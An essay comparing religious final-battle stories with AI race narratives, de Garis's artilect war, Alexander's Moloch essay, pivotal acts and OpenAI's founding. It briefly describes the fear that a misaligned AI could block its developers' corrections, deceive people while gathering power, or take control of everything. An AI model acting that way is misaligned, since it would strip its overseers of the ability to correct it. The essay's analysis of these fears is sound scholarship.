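# Final-battle motifs in AI race narratives and pivotal-act proposals

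## What is the final-battle motif, and which ideas about AI are compared with it?

The final-battle motif is a story pattern in which one encounter permanently settles a long struggle between good and evil. English speakers usually call that encounter Armageddon, after the place where the kings of the world gather for war in the Bible's Book of Revelation. Zoroastrian, Jewish and Christian writers used the pattern in their eschatology, or teaching about the end times. Some writers on artificial intelligence now see it in three parts of the debate about AI risk: accounts of a race to build the first very powerful AI, claims that some adversary must not win that race, and proposals for a single decisive act to make the future safe.

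Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of the old texts, which people often misremember. Revelation, for example, doesn't contain much of a battle. It also never uses the word "Antichrist", as the historian L. Michael White pointed out in Frontline's interviews on *The Book of Revelation*.

The word "apocalyptic" also misleads. In modern English an apocalypse is a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, as the biblical scholar John J. Collins (2002) noted in *Apocalypticism in the Dead Sea Scrolls*. The Greek word means an uncovering, and an ancient apocalypse is a book in which a seer learns what is really going on by receiving visions or travelling up to heaven. White puts the number that survive at thirty or forty. Robert Cornwall's review of Collins's later book on the outlook behind these texts, *Apocalypticism as a Worldview in Ancient Judaism* (2026), gives its main points: history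 runs on a fixed course towards an end; forces beyond human control govern the world, and people can understand them only through revelation; and the end always leads to a new creation or a new kind of life, free of death and decay. A battle with a monster is one of the mythic frameworks writers used to express this outlook, but Collins does not tie it to any single myth. A text can therefore be apocalyptic without containing a final battle. It can also contain a final battle without being apocalyptic, as the War Scroll from Qumran will show.

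### The fight before it was final

Stories of a god battling a monster are older than the idea that such a battle will come at the end of time. People across the ancient Near East and the Greek world told versions of what scholars call the combat myth. *Why is John's Apocalypse so Bloody?* (Palmer, 2023) sets out its usual plot, in which a dragon or serpent challenges the gods and drives them from power. One of the gods, usually a storm god, then kills it and becomes chief god, and order returns to the world. In Babylon, Marduk killed Tiamat and made the cosmos from her corpse. At Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, Baal fought Yam, the sea. In Greece, Zeus fought Typhon, and in one version he lost the first fight and needed his sinews restored before he could fight again.

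Only gods and monsters fight in these stories. Humans live in the world that the victory secures, and Near Eastern kings claimed some of the victory's prestige by acting out the dragon-slaying in ritual or taking names that recalled the god who did it. The fight does not end history. In the Babylonian poem, it comes near the beginning, before history starts. The winners also seldom get rid of their enemy completely. In Hesiod, Zeus throws Typhon into Tartarus, but the winds that wreck ships still come from Typhon.

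The German scholar Hermann Gunkel argued in 1895 that a chapter of Revelation drew on the Babylonian version of the combat myth. Adela Yarbro Collins made the fuller case in *The Combat Myth in the Book of Revelation* (1976). She focused on Revelation 12, where a dragon waits to devour a woman's child at birth, and argued that both this chapter and the book as a whole take their main plot from the combat myth. According to Palmer, scholars have widely accepted this argument but have been less willing to accept her claim that the chapter derives from one particular Greek story, about the goddess Leto, her son Apollo and the serpent Python. If the general thesis is right, the writer of Revelation inherited the monster, the champion and the throne, and had to add a date at the end of the world and a moral meaning for the two sides.

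### Zoroastrian renewal

Both additions appear clearly in Zoroastrianism, the ancient Iranian religion of the prophet Zarathushtra, or Zoroaster. Its good creator is Ohrmazd (Ahura Mazda in the older texts). His opponent is Ahriman, an evil spirit whom Ohrmazd did not create and who broke into the good world from outside. In the late sources, the world exists to serve in the battle between them, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Eschatology i. In Zoroastrianism and Zoroastrian Influence*. The battle ends in the *frašō.kərəti*, the "making wonderful", when the dead rise, evil permanently loses its power, and creation becomes perfect again.

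Who brings this about depends on the age of the text. In the Encyclopaedia Iranica article *Frašō.kərəti*, Almut Hintze traces the change. In the Gathas, the oldest hymns, the task belongs to Zarathushtra and his followers, who ask to be the people "who will make this life excellent" and may have expected to see it in their lifetimes. A later hymn, Yasht 19, places the renewal further in the future and gives the leading part to a single saviour, who rises from a lake carrying a weapon that earlier heroes bore. His companions advance with him, and Ahriman retreats powerless.

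The fullest accounts are in the Pahlavi books, which are much later still. In *The Bundahishn ("Creation"), or Knowledge from the Zand*, the saviour Soshyant spends fifty-seven years raising the dead, assisted by fifteen men and fifteen maidens. Metal melts in the mountains and runs over the earth like a river, and everybody has to walk through it. It feels like warm milk to the righteous and like molten metal to the wicked, but all of them come out pure, and families meet again on the far side. The fighting starts only after this, and it is brief. Each archangel seizes the demon who is its opposite. Ohrmazd comes down as a priest, holding a sacred girdle, and the formula that goes with the girdle is enough to defeat Ahriman, who runs back into the dark through the passage by which he first entered. Human beings help with the resurrection and the sacrifice, but the spirits do the fighting,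 and the encyclopaedia's article on eschatology describes man as "but a tool in the hands of the supreme powers".

The details vary from book to book. In one, the battle comes before the resurrection. The wicked also fare worse in some accounts, where they are damned for eternity, and in the summary in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Apocalyptic i. In Zoroastrianism*, sinners perish in the metal. Ahriman's fate is unclear because the theologians found it awkward to say that a being nobody had created could cease to exist, but they agreed that he could do no more harm.

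Scholars disagree about whether Jewish writers took the idea from Iran. Encyclopaedia Iranica leans towards borrowing, because a universal resurrection and judgement appear rather abruptly in Jewish writing after the Old Testament period. The dates complicate this view, because the complete Zoroastrian scheme survives only in the Pahlavi books, which are much later than the first Jewish texts with similar ideas.

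### Gog and the Sons of Light

The Hebrew Bible's version of the great last invasion is in Ezekiel 38 and 39. Gog, a prince from the land of Magog, leads a coalition of distant nations against Israelites who have returned from exile and live in unwalled villages. Gog comes for plunder, but God also drags him there with hooks in his jaws. God defeats the invaders without an Israelite army, sending earthquake, plague, hail and burning sulphur, and they turn their swords on one another. Only afterwards do the Israelites act, burning the abandoned weapons as fuel for seven years and spending seven months burying the dead. A vision of a new temple follows. Gog is not a supernatural figure in these chapters, and the Hebrew phrase that dates his attack may mean only "in later days", so Ezekiel may not have been describing the end of history, though later readers mostly assumed that he was.

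The faithful are expected to do much more in the War Scroll, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls from the first cave at Qumran. The main copy dates from around the time of Herod or a little after. The scroll is a plan for a war between the Sons of Light and the Sons of Darkness, the army of an evil spirit named Belial. In the first column, as translated in COJS's *The Scroll of the War of the Sons of Light*, the two sides meet in seven "lots", or engagements. The Sons of Light prevail in three, and Belial's army forces them back in three. In the seventh, "the great hand of God" overcomes Belial and all his angels, and his men perish forever. Heavenly beings and humans are on the battlefield together, on a day that God appointed "from ancient times".

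Much of the rest is military planning. The fighting takes thirty-five years, and sabbath years of rest bring the total to forty. The whole congregation fights together for six years, followed by twenty-nine years of separate campaigns, beginning with Mesopotamia and ending with ten years against the descendants of Japheth. Trumpets signal assembly, ambush, pursuit and retreat, each with its own inscription, such as "Mysteries of God to wipe out wickedness" on the ambush trumpets. Philip Davies's *War Rule (1QM)* (1992) describes the regulations that follow, which cover weapons and formations for infantry and cavalry, set age limits for each, and bar women and children from the camp. Priests command throughout. The warrior messiah one might expect to lead such an army is absent, apart from a passing mention of a "Prince of the Congregation" on a shield, and angels or God himself take that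 role.

Scholars disagree about how seriously anyone meant to use this plan. Yigael Yadin, who edited the scroll, thought it was practical preparation for war with Rome. But the priests direct every manoeuvre by trumpet and the enemy falls or flees on cue, and other scholars have read the scroll as an ideal, perhaps even as a text for worship. Davies thinks a war with Rome is a plausible background but admits this is speculation. He also notes that stricter definitions of an apocalypse exclude the scroll. Its form is closer to that of a Hellenistic army manual.

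The scroll also describes two conflicts that do not fit together well: a seven-stage battle between light and darkness, and a forty-year war in which Israel fights the nations one after another. Davies argued that the dualism, the division of the world into a good side and an evil side, belongs to the latest layers of the text, and that the nationalist war plan is older. Peter von der Osten-Sacken had argued for the opposite order. Davies's view is more interesting here because, on his account, later writers turned an ordinary war, or a plan for one, into the final battle.

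### Revelation

A man who calls himself John wrote Revelation in about 96 CE, a generation after Roman troops destroyed the temple in Jerusalem. His enemy is Rome. Yarbro Collins explains in the Frontline interviews that he calls it Babylon because Babylon had destroyed the first temple and Rome had destroyed the second. John regarded Roman power as illegitimate and worship of the emperor as idolatry, a harder line than many Jews and Christians of his time took. In his visions, two beasts represent Roman power and emperor worship, and the dragon behind them is Satan.

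In chapter 16 of Revelation, demonic spirits assemble the kings of the whole world at Armageddon, but no fighting follows. An angel empties a bowl into the air, and an earthquake splits the great city. In chapter 19, Christ rides out of heaven on a white horse with the armies of heaven behind him. The beast and the kings gather to fight him, but in the next verse the beast is captured. Palmer compares this with older myths, in which Zeus and Typhon throw mountains at each other, and concludes that John left the battle out on purpose. Christ's only weapon is a sword that comes from his mouth, which most interpreters connect with the word of God. His armies wear white linen, and John doesn't describe them fighting.

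After the first battle, Satan spends a thousand years in chains. He then comes out, deceives the nations again (John now calls them Gog and Magog) and surrounds the city of the saints. Fire from heaven consumes the army, and Satan joins the beast in a lake of fire. Both final conflicts end almost as soon as the armies are in place. White warns against reading Revelation as a chronological sequence, since its series of seven seals, trumpets and bowls keep returning to the same point. It is therefore reasonable to treat the gathering of armies in chapter 16 and their defeat in chapter 19 as one event.

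The faithful have no weapons in Revelation's battles. In chapter 12, they conquer the dragon by the blood of the Lamb and by their testimony, and many of them die for it. Richard Bauckham argues in *The Book of Revelation as a Christian War Scroll* (1988) that John knew Jewish traditions of an end-time holy war, like the one in the Qumran scroll, and reworked them so that faithful witness, to the point of martyrdom, replaces armed violence as the means of victory.

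Revelation is still a very bloody book. A 2023 essay from Baylor University stresses that it is the only New Testament book in which Jesus treads the winepress of God's wrath, an image in which blood runs as high as a horse's bridle for about two hundred miles. Interpreters disagree about whose blood is on the rider's robe, though on either reading the saints kill nobody. Palmer thinks the blood is the rider's own, because the robe is already bloody before the battle starts. Others, drawing on a passage in Isaiah, think it is his enemies'.

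### Six features

The six features in the table are a working list, made for this comparison from the texts above. No ancient author listed what a final battle requires, and a different selection of texts would have given a somewhat different list.

| Feature | Combat myth | Zoroastrian books | Ezekiel 38–39 | War Scroll | Revelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moral sides | Weak: order against disorder | Yes | Weak: Israel against an invader | Yes, in the battle of light and darkness | Yes |
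| One decisive encounter | Yes, often after an early defeat | Yes, in the Pahlavi books | Yes | Blurred by decades of further war | No: two, a thousand years apart |
| An enemy who cannot be bargained with | Yes | Ahriman, yes; wicked people, often no | Yes | Yes | The dragon, yes; the nations may repent |
| A permanent result | Usually no | Yes | Lasting peace, perhaps within history | Yes | Yes, after the second conflict |
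| A foretold victory | No: the story is set in the past | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A set role for human beings | None in the fight | Fighters in the Gathas, helpers later | Burning weapons, burying the dead | Soldiers under priests | Witnesses and martyrs |

The combat myth lacks the most features of the final-battle motif, as one would expect of a precursor. Only the Zoroastrian books come close to having them all. Revelation's vocabulary is widely borrowed, but the book does not fully meet the criterion of a final battle.

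In these entries, the leader of the evil side is always an enemy "who cannot be bargained with", meaning that the good side can deal with him only by defeating him. This is not always true of his followers. The War Scroll allows no survivors, and one trumpet inscription announces that mercy is withdrawn from all who hate God. Palmer argues that in Revelation repentance is open to the nations and may even be one of the book's aims, an offer that no monster's ally receives in the older myths. The *Bundahishn* goes furthest, because the wicked walk out of the metal and join their relatives in praising Ohrmazd.

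A foretold victory means that the audience knows beforehand who will win. Collins finds this fixed history in apocalyptic thought generally, and it makes the sixth feature odd. If God settled the day and the outcome long ago, nothing people do can change the result, yet in all the texts that look to the future, people have something to do. (2 Thessalonians, a New Testament letter, also includes a restrainer who holds back the final evil for a time.) Someone who took the War Scroll to heart might start training to fight, while someone who followed Revelation would refuse to worship the emperor and wait to be arrested. The label "final battle" can therefore cover beliefs that lead people to fight, endure or do nothing.

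### The ideas about AI

People have used apocalyptic language outside religion for some time. According to Cornwall, Collins recognises a secular form, in which people use this language to describe disasters that humans cause, such as nuclear war or the effects of climate change. The fears and hopes about AI that lend themselves to the same language rest on four basic ideas.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every domain, including scientific research and political persuasion. AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train a system by rewarding results they can measure, and the system may learn to pursue the measurement, or something that happened to accompany it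 in training, instead of what the developers wanted. Developers can repair this fault in a weak system, but the fear is that a more capable system could prevent them from doing so.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion hypothesis in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. If every improvement makes the next come sooner, ability rises rapidly. If improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or have to wait for slow experiments and new hardware, the rise may be gradual. The speed matters because in a fast enough explosion, a lead of months could become one that nobody else can close.

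In a race narrative, companies or states compete to build AGI, and the first to succeed gains lasting power. "Pivotal act" is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, usually by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AGI.

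## Who has found a final battle in writing about AI?

Most scholarly work on AI and the end of the world goes back to Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect a transformation that will let them live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by robotics and AI researchers, but his list does not include a battle.

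Later writers on AI have used "apocalypse", "Armageddon" and "Antichrist" rather loosely, and several of them describe an ending in which nobody fights.

### Salvation by progress

Geraci's main evidence comes from four books: *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men expected computers to improve exponentially until machines could think as well as people, and soon afterwards far better. People would then "upload" themselves by copying their minds into machines, and nobody would have to die, since anyone can copy software.

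Each of Geraci's elements has a counterpart in these books. The alienation comes from having a body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and wears out after a few decades. Moravec thought the worst part of a person's death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The new world is a virtual one that spreads until it fills the universe, which Moravec called a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil described as the universe waking up. Uploading supplies the new bodies, and powerful enough computers could bring back the dead by simulating them. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the end comes in two stages, as it does in Revelation. First technology makes a paradise on earth, corresponding to Christ's thousand-year reign, and then biological life gives way altogether. Moravec and Kurzweil have no equivalent of Satan's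 last revolt, which comes between the two stages in Revelation.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, writes that the ancient movements expected God to defeat the forces of evil that make good people suffer. He uses the same verb for Moravec and Kurzweil, who he says expect evolution, continued by technology, to defeat the limits of the body. This is still a dualism, with mind and knowledge on the good side and flesh and ignorance on the bad. But the bad side consists entirely of conditions, so it has no leader or plans.

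The final battle seems to be missing from Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts because neither describes an opponent with a will of its own. Moravec did consider badly behaved machines, but he thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers would soon stop making it. Confidence that progress will win doesn't explain the absence, because victory is just as certain in the War Scroll and Revelation, and both still describe armies gathering for battle.

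Novelists who borrowed these ideas had to put the conflict back in, because plots need things to go wrong. Geraci's examples are Charles Stross, whose domineering machines use uploaded human minds as money, and Cory Doctorow, who built a murder mystery around uploading.

Moravec and Kurzweil are therefore apocalyptic in roughly Collins's sense, but they don't describe a final battle. Their books are mostly about rescue, so they aren't typical of the present debate about AI risk, which is mostly about danger.

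Geraci also claimed that these expectations result from the Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture. He contrasted the West with Japan, where Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories brought in their first industrial robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The contrast is good evidence that people can tell stories about robots that don't involve uploading, but weaker evidence that Moravec got his story from Revelation, since people of every religion, and of none, have wanted not to die. For his 2010 book, also titled *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life.

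### The search for an enemy

The computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Geraci cited the historian David Noble on the place of technology in the war against the Antichrist but never discussed whom Christians had taken the Antichrist to be. Ali notes that they had often named specific enemies. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who fought the crusaders, as an Antichrist figure, and Martin Luther later identified the papacy as the Antichrist. Christopher Columbus shared Joachim's outlook and thought he had a mission to free Jerusalem from the infidels.

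Ali builds a larger argument on this history. Western Christendom, he says, formed its identity against a Muslim enemy from the Crusades onwards, and European empires turned that habit into a worldwide racial order. He uses "White Crisis" for the anxiety white people feel when others challenge their dominance, and he reads talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) partly as a response to it. Europeans once ranked themselves as human and the people they colonised as less than human. As that ranking loses its authority, Ali argues, transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits through technology) adds a rank above human, which white Westerners will occupy even if everyone else now counts as human.

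Ali calls this a "race war", and in a note he insists that race war is real and already under way. It isn't a final battle, though, because it has lasted for centuries, it has no appointed day, and Ali promises victory to nobody. He also rejects the idea of a timeless "cosmic war" between Islam and the West, because he thinks particular historical events produced the hostility.

Ali's evidence is stronger on Christian history than on AI. He is persuasive on how readily Christians identified the Antichrist with a current rival, which is worth remembering when writers on AI name a particular country as the adversary. For AI, he relies on its prophets being mostly white, male and Western, on their intellectual ancestry, and on details such as a 2017 *Wired* feature on "Earth's Guardians" with a photograph of six white Europeans. He quotes no passage in which Moravec or Kurzweil names a Muslim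 or non-white enemy. He also allows that the strategy he detects may be merely rhetorical, and that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism without being its sole cause. Geraci took the criticism well. He and Robinson included the article in the symposium they were introducing and called it a "powerful remonstrance".

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) comes closer to describing a battle. It sets out six stages in stories about a violent passage to utopia: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, an intervention, and the utopia itself. The conflict between good and evil peaks at the fourth stage. In the AI version, superintelligence is the Antichrist, because it may deceive people and gather power while appearing kind. The researcher who works out how to give it human values takes the role that God has in the religious stories.

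A story can fit all six stages of Thelot's scheme without anybody fighting, since Thelot's other example of the fourth stage is an approaching asteroid. The Antichrist comparison also fits poorly at the climax. If the researchers succeed, the machine never turns on anyone and there is no Antichrist to defeat. If they fail, the Antichrist wins, which contradicts Revelation. Thelot concludes that the likeness makes the warnings less relevant to policy, but that is separate from whether they contain a battle. The vocabulary has spread beyond the critics. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "techno-eschatology" as a philosophy of war, and the investor Peter Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist.

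In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, the philosopher Émile Torres sees a second "Armageddon Lobby" in Silicon Valley, arguably more powerful than the first. Some scholars use that name for American Christians who believe that the world cannot end without a Jewish state in Palestine, a belief that has influenced US policy in the Middle East.

Members of this second lobby expect digital minds to replace biological ones. Torres distinguishes the belief that this will happen from the belief that it should. Elon Musk made the prediction when he wrote that humanity increasingly looks like a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer. The computer scientist Richard Sutton also endorsed the change, arguing that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it." Torres finds some sympathy for replacement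 in Yudkowsky too, although Yudkowsky opposes building superintelligence in the near future. Yudkowsky said in an interview that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to bring about superintelligences that cared for each other and had fun. He added that people do not face that choice now.

Torres's comparison works well as a point about influence, because in both cases people with access to power act on a belief about where history has to end. But Sutton expects a handover rather than the battle the Christians expect. The industry's own announcements sound more like Genesis than Revelation. *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), published in The Immanent Frame, presents technology leaders as prophets of a beginning and has the investor Marc Andreessen reciting what "we believe" as if it were a creed. It mentions Torres among the critics suspicious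 of this tone.

The combative tone of Torres's article is Torres's own. The article ends with a call to stop the replacement of humanity as urgently as people would try to stop a killer asteroid. Torres also borrows the risk scholar Luke Kemp's phrase "Agents of Doom" for companies such as OpenAI. Decades earlier, an AI researcher had predicted a war between people who want to build humanity's successors and people who, like Torres, want to prevent that.

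### The artilect war

De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, expected brain-like computers to become the main issue in world politics during the twenty-first century. By 1997 he had named the two sides in a war over these machines the Cosmists and the Terrans. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, shared the names with a mailing list after *Wired* interviewed de Garis. Finney noticed that Moravec had imagined much the same machines but no war, because he thought they would move into space and leave the earth alone, at least for a while.

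*The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper by de Garis, summarizes the theory. An artilect, or artificial intellect, is a machine with "godlike" mental powers. Cosmists want to build artilects, and Terrans want to stop them. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans would treat them as Cosmists, since an advanced Cyborg would be mostly machine.

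De Garis bases the word "godlike" on a comparison of processing speeds. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that can signal up to ten times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bits per second. He expected that by about 2020 engineers would be able to store a bit on a single atom. A hand-held device that switched its atoms every femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second) would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. That date has passed without such a device. The comparison also covers only raw processing, and de Garis concedes that somebody would still have to make the machine intelligent, using what neuroscience had learned about brains.

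In de Garis's scenario, the path to war begins with household robots that get cleverer every year. People start to ask whether anyone should set a limit, and political parties form around the question. Panic grows, assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs burn robot factories. The Terrans then realise that they have to strike while their opponents are still human, because they could not defeat an artilect once it existed. They seize the global government that de Garis expects by the middle of the century and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs, reasoning that a few million deaths are better than the end of the species. But the Cosmists have been reading the Terrans' arguments for years and have armed themselves.

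De Garis argues that the Cosmists won't back down because curiosity is part of human nature, artificial brains will by then be the world's largest industry, and neither the American nor the Chinese military can risk letting the other get ahead. He also expects many Cosmists to have found a "scientist's religion" in the project.

De Garis's story is a theory of preventive war, with no supernatural element. One side attacks because its chances are getting worse and the stakes seem to justify any loss. The weak point is the step from politics to violence. De Garis imagines people asking whether humanity should cap the intelligence of machines, but no one in his story tries to negotiate, and he never considers how a cap might work, who could inspect the factories, or whether some Cosmists would settle for a delay.

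His estimate of the death toll is weaker still. He plots the dead of the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), and extends the curve to the late twenty-first century, where it reaches billions, which he calls "gigadeath". The curve is based on only three wars, the last of which ended in 1945. It also doesn't depend on artilects, since de Garis says that billions would be the characteristic toll of any major war at that date. His background figures are inconsistent too. The 2008 paper puts political deaths in the twentieth century at about 300 million, while *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* gives about 200 million.

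De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the result was generally between 60–40 and 40–60. He concluded that an even split would make the conflict more bitter. But he also observed that most people, like himself, were highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people seem unlikely to join a war of extermination. Asked which camp he belonged to, he said both. When he wrote the 2008 paper, he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain.

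De Garis means the war literally. He variously writes that it "may" come, that it is "likely" and that it "will" kill billions, but he told the Discovery Channel in 2000 that he truly feared for his grandchildren. He uses "gods" figuratively, to describe what the machines could do and how their makers would feel about them. He hardly mentions good and evil, and he gives each side a reasonable case. He predicts the war but not who wins. The only hint is that the 2001 version of his book follows the chapter on the war with one on "The Artilect Era".

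### Moloch

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a final battle with gods on both sides and no armies in his essay *Meditations on Moloch*, published on 30 July 2014. In the Bible, Moloch is the god to whom people sacrifice their children, and Allen Ginsberg made him an emblem of modern civilisation in the poem *Howl*. Alexander used him to explain why people keep up arrangements they all hate.

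In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, people compete for something, such as profit or military strength, and one of them finds that giving up something else of value brings an advantage. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, nobody is ahead, and the thing they gave up is gone. In an arms race, for example, every country would be better off if all of them spent less on weapons, but a country that disarms alone invites attack. Alexander's most extreme example is a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anybody who refuses or objects. Every citizen may hate the rule but still obey it for fear of the others.

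Alexander thinks four things now keep competition from destroying everything people care about: resources are plentiful, cruelty has physical limits (starving workers produce little), companies and politicians have to please the public, and people can make and enforce agreements. He expects technology to wear away these protections. An employer with robots, for instance, no longer needs workers' goodwill. Competition could then eliminate art, love and finally consciousness.

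His way out is the intelligence explosion. If one AI pulled far enough ahead of everything else, it could permanently suppress all competition. If it shared human values, it would then protect them for as long as it ruled, like a gardener put in charge of the universe. In the essay's imagery, only a god can kill Moloch, and humanity has one on its side, Elua, the god of flowers, free love and everything soft and fragile.

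Alexander is open about the metaphor. He says that nobody really believes an ancient demon causes the world's troubles, and that picturing the system as a person helps people notice how little it resembles one. Writers around him often use the same device. LessWrong has an entry on it, *Eldritch Analogies*, which gives the earlier example of Yudkowsky naming evolution after Azathoth, a blind idiot god from horror fiction.

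Although the monster is a figure of speech, Alexander hopes somebody will build the gardener as a real machine. Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on otherness and control in the age of AGI, identifies the gardener with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order coordinated enough to escape such traps altogether. Alexander writes, "I really do want to rule the universe", and then explains that he would like humans, or something that respects them, to rule it.

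Picturing Moloch as a monster suggests killing it, but the trap it stands for is a set of incentives. The people caught in it would often be glad to stop if they could trust the others to stop too, and laws and treaties can sometimes give them that trust. Even a critical reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, accepts that perverse incentives cause many of the world's problems, so the disagreement is about how far ordinary remedies can go. Alexander doubts that they can go far enough, because any community that restrains itself still has to compete with outsiders who don't. Carlsmith replies that this depends on unsettled facts, such as how badly goodness does in competition and how well minds more capable than ours would cooperate.

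Carlsmith also worries about the champion. Alexander wrote that if you put someone with a god's-eye view in charge of everything, "then you risk Stalin". Carlsmith reads Alexander as having decided, by the end of the essay, to accept much of that risk, and sees the same willingness in Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act. The moral contrast is also less clear than the imagery suggests. People fear a misaligned AI because it would take control of everything and shape the universe to its own ends, but the gardener would do that too. The two differ in what they value, and Carlsmith takes this as a reason to be wary, since most people think well of their own values.

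The nearest ancient parallel is the combat myth, in which a champion such as the Babylonian god Marduk takes charge of the world, much as Alexander wants his gardener to do. Unlike Marduk, the gardener is something people would have to build. The table compares Alexander and de Garis with Moravec and Kurzweil on the six features from the religious texts.

| Feature | Moravec and Kurzweil | De Garis | Alexander |
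|---|---|---|---|
| Two moral sides | Weak: mind against the limits of the body | Two sides, neither of them evil | Yes in the imagery; literally, human values against a mindless process |
| One decisive encounter | No | Yes, a world war | Yes, when one AI outstrips everything else |
| An enemy who cannot be bargained with | Death and ignorance, which have no will | Other people, though nobody tries | A set of incentives, though the people caught in it can bargain |
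| A permanent result | Yes | Probably, if anyone builds artilects | Yes |
| A foretold victory | Yes | No: he foretells only the war | No |
| A set role for human beings | Building the machines, then joining them | Fighting each other | Building the champion |

Writing about AI differs most from the religious pattern in the row on foretold victory. Moravec and Kurzweil are sure of the outcome but describe no battle, while de Garis and Alexander describe a decisive encounter that either side could win. This changes the reader's role, because Alexander thinks that humanity could lose and that the outcome depends partly on who starts working on the problem.

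## How did the race to AGI become a struggle against an enemy?

Moravec and Kurzweil gave their readers no enemy to fight. A race narrative always has one, because part of the danger comes from other people who want to build the same machine. In 2015, OpenAI's founders worried about Google. By 2024, the best-known American versions of the story applied nearly the same reasoning to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

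### The argument for racing

The argument has five steps:

1. AGI is near.
2. AGI will soon lead to superintelligence.
3. Whoever has superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
4. The rival would use that advantage to tyrannise people, or would be careless and lose control of its AI.
5. Our side must therefore be first.

How near AGI is and how quickly superintelligence would follow are questions of fact. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Timelines have shortened a lot since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few think it is already here. The argument that superintelligence would quickly follow relies on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

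The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether the front-runner gets one depends on how long its lead is compared with how long the intelligence explosion takes. If one project is six months ahead and AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, the leader finishes this transition before the follower starts it, and the follower has only ordinary software to use against a superintelligence. If the same transition takes ten years, the follower passes through each stage six months late and has plenty of time to copy the leader, steal from it or find allies. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could still decide not to dominate anybody.

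This too is a factual claim, and a disputed one. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds that much work on AI policy relies on it without stating it. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think that spies would soon wipe out any lead. New inventions also have to be procured and manufactured before an army can use them.

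The claim about the rival combines a factual prediction about how a government would behave with such power with the moral judgement that tyranny is bad. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that tyranny is bad, but people do dispute the moral judgement that our side would use the same power better.

Even then, the case for racing rests on two more factual assumptions, that racing makes a good outcome more likely and that there is no safer alternative, such as an agreement to go slowly. Someone could believe that AGI is close and that a dictator would misuse it, and still oppose racing because they think racing would make everybody careless.

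### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI began with a short version of this argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that came out during Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

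OpenAI's founders soon began to describe their competition with DeepMind, the Google-owned London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in moral terms. On the day they announced OpenAI in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to offer OpenAI's recruits much more money, and told Musk that it seemed to be "planning to go to war over this". He said the recruits were in good spirits because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon, Musk wrote to the team that they were badly outgunned, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". Two months later, he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

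Musk feared that one person or company would control AGI, and the founders first proposed spreading the technology widely. Brockman thought that if many agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This plan did not require defeating Google. But Altman had also written that the mission was to create the first general AI, with five people deciding how to use it when it was unclear what was good for the world. OpenAI was therefore trying to prevent a concentration of power by building AGI first, which would have concentrated power in OpenAI.

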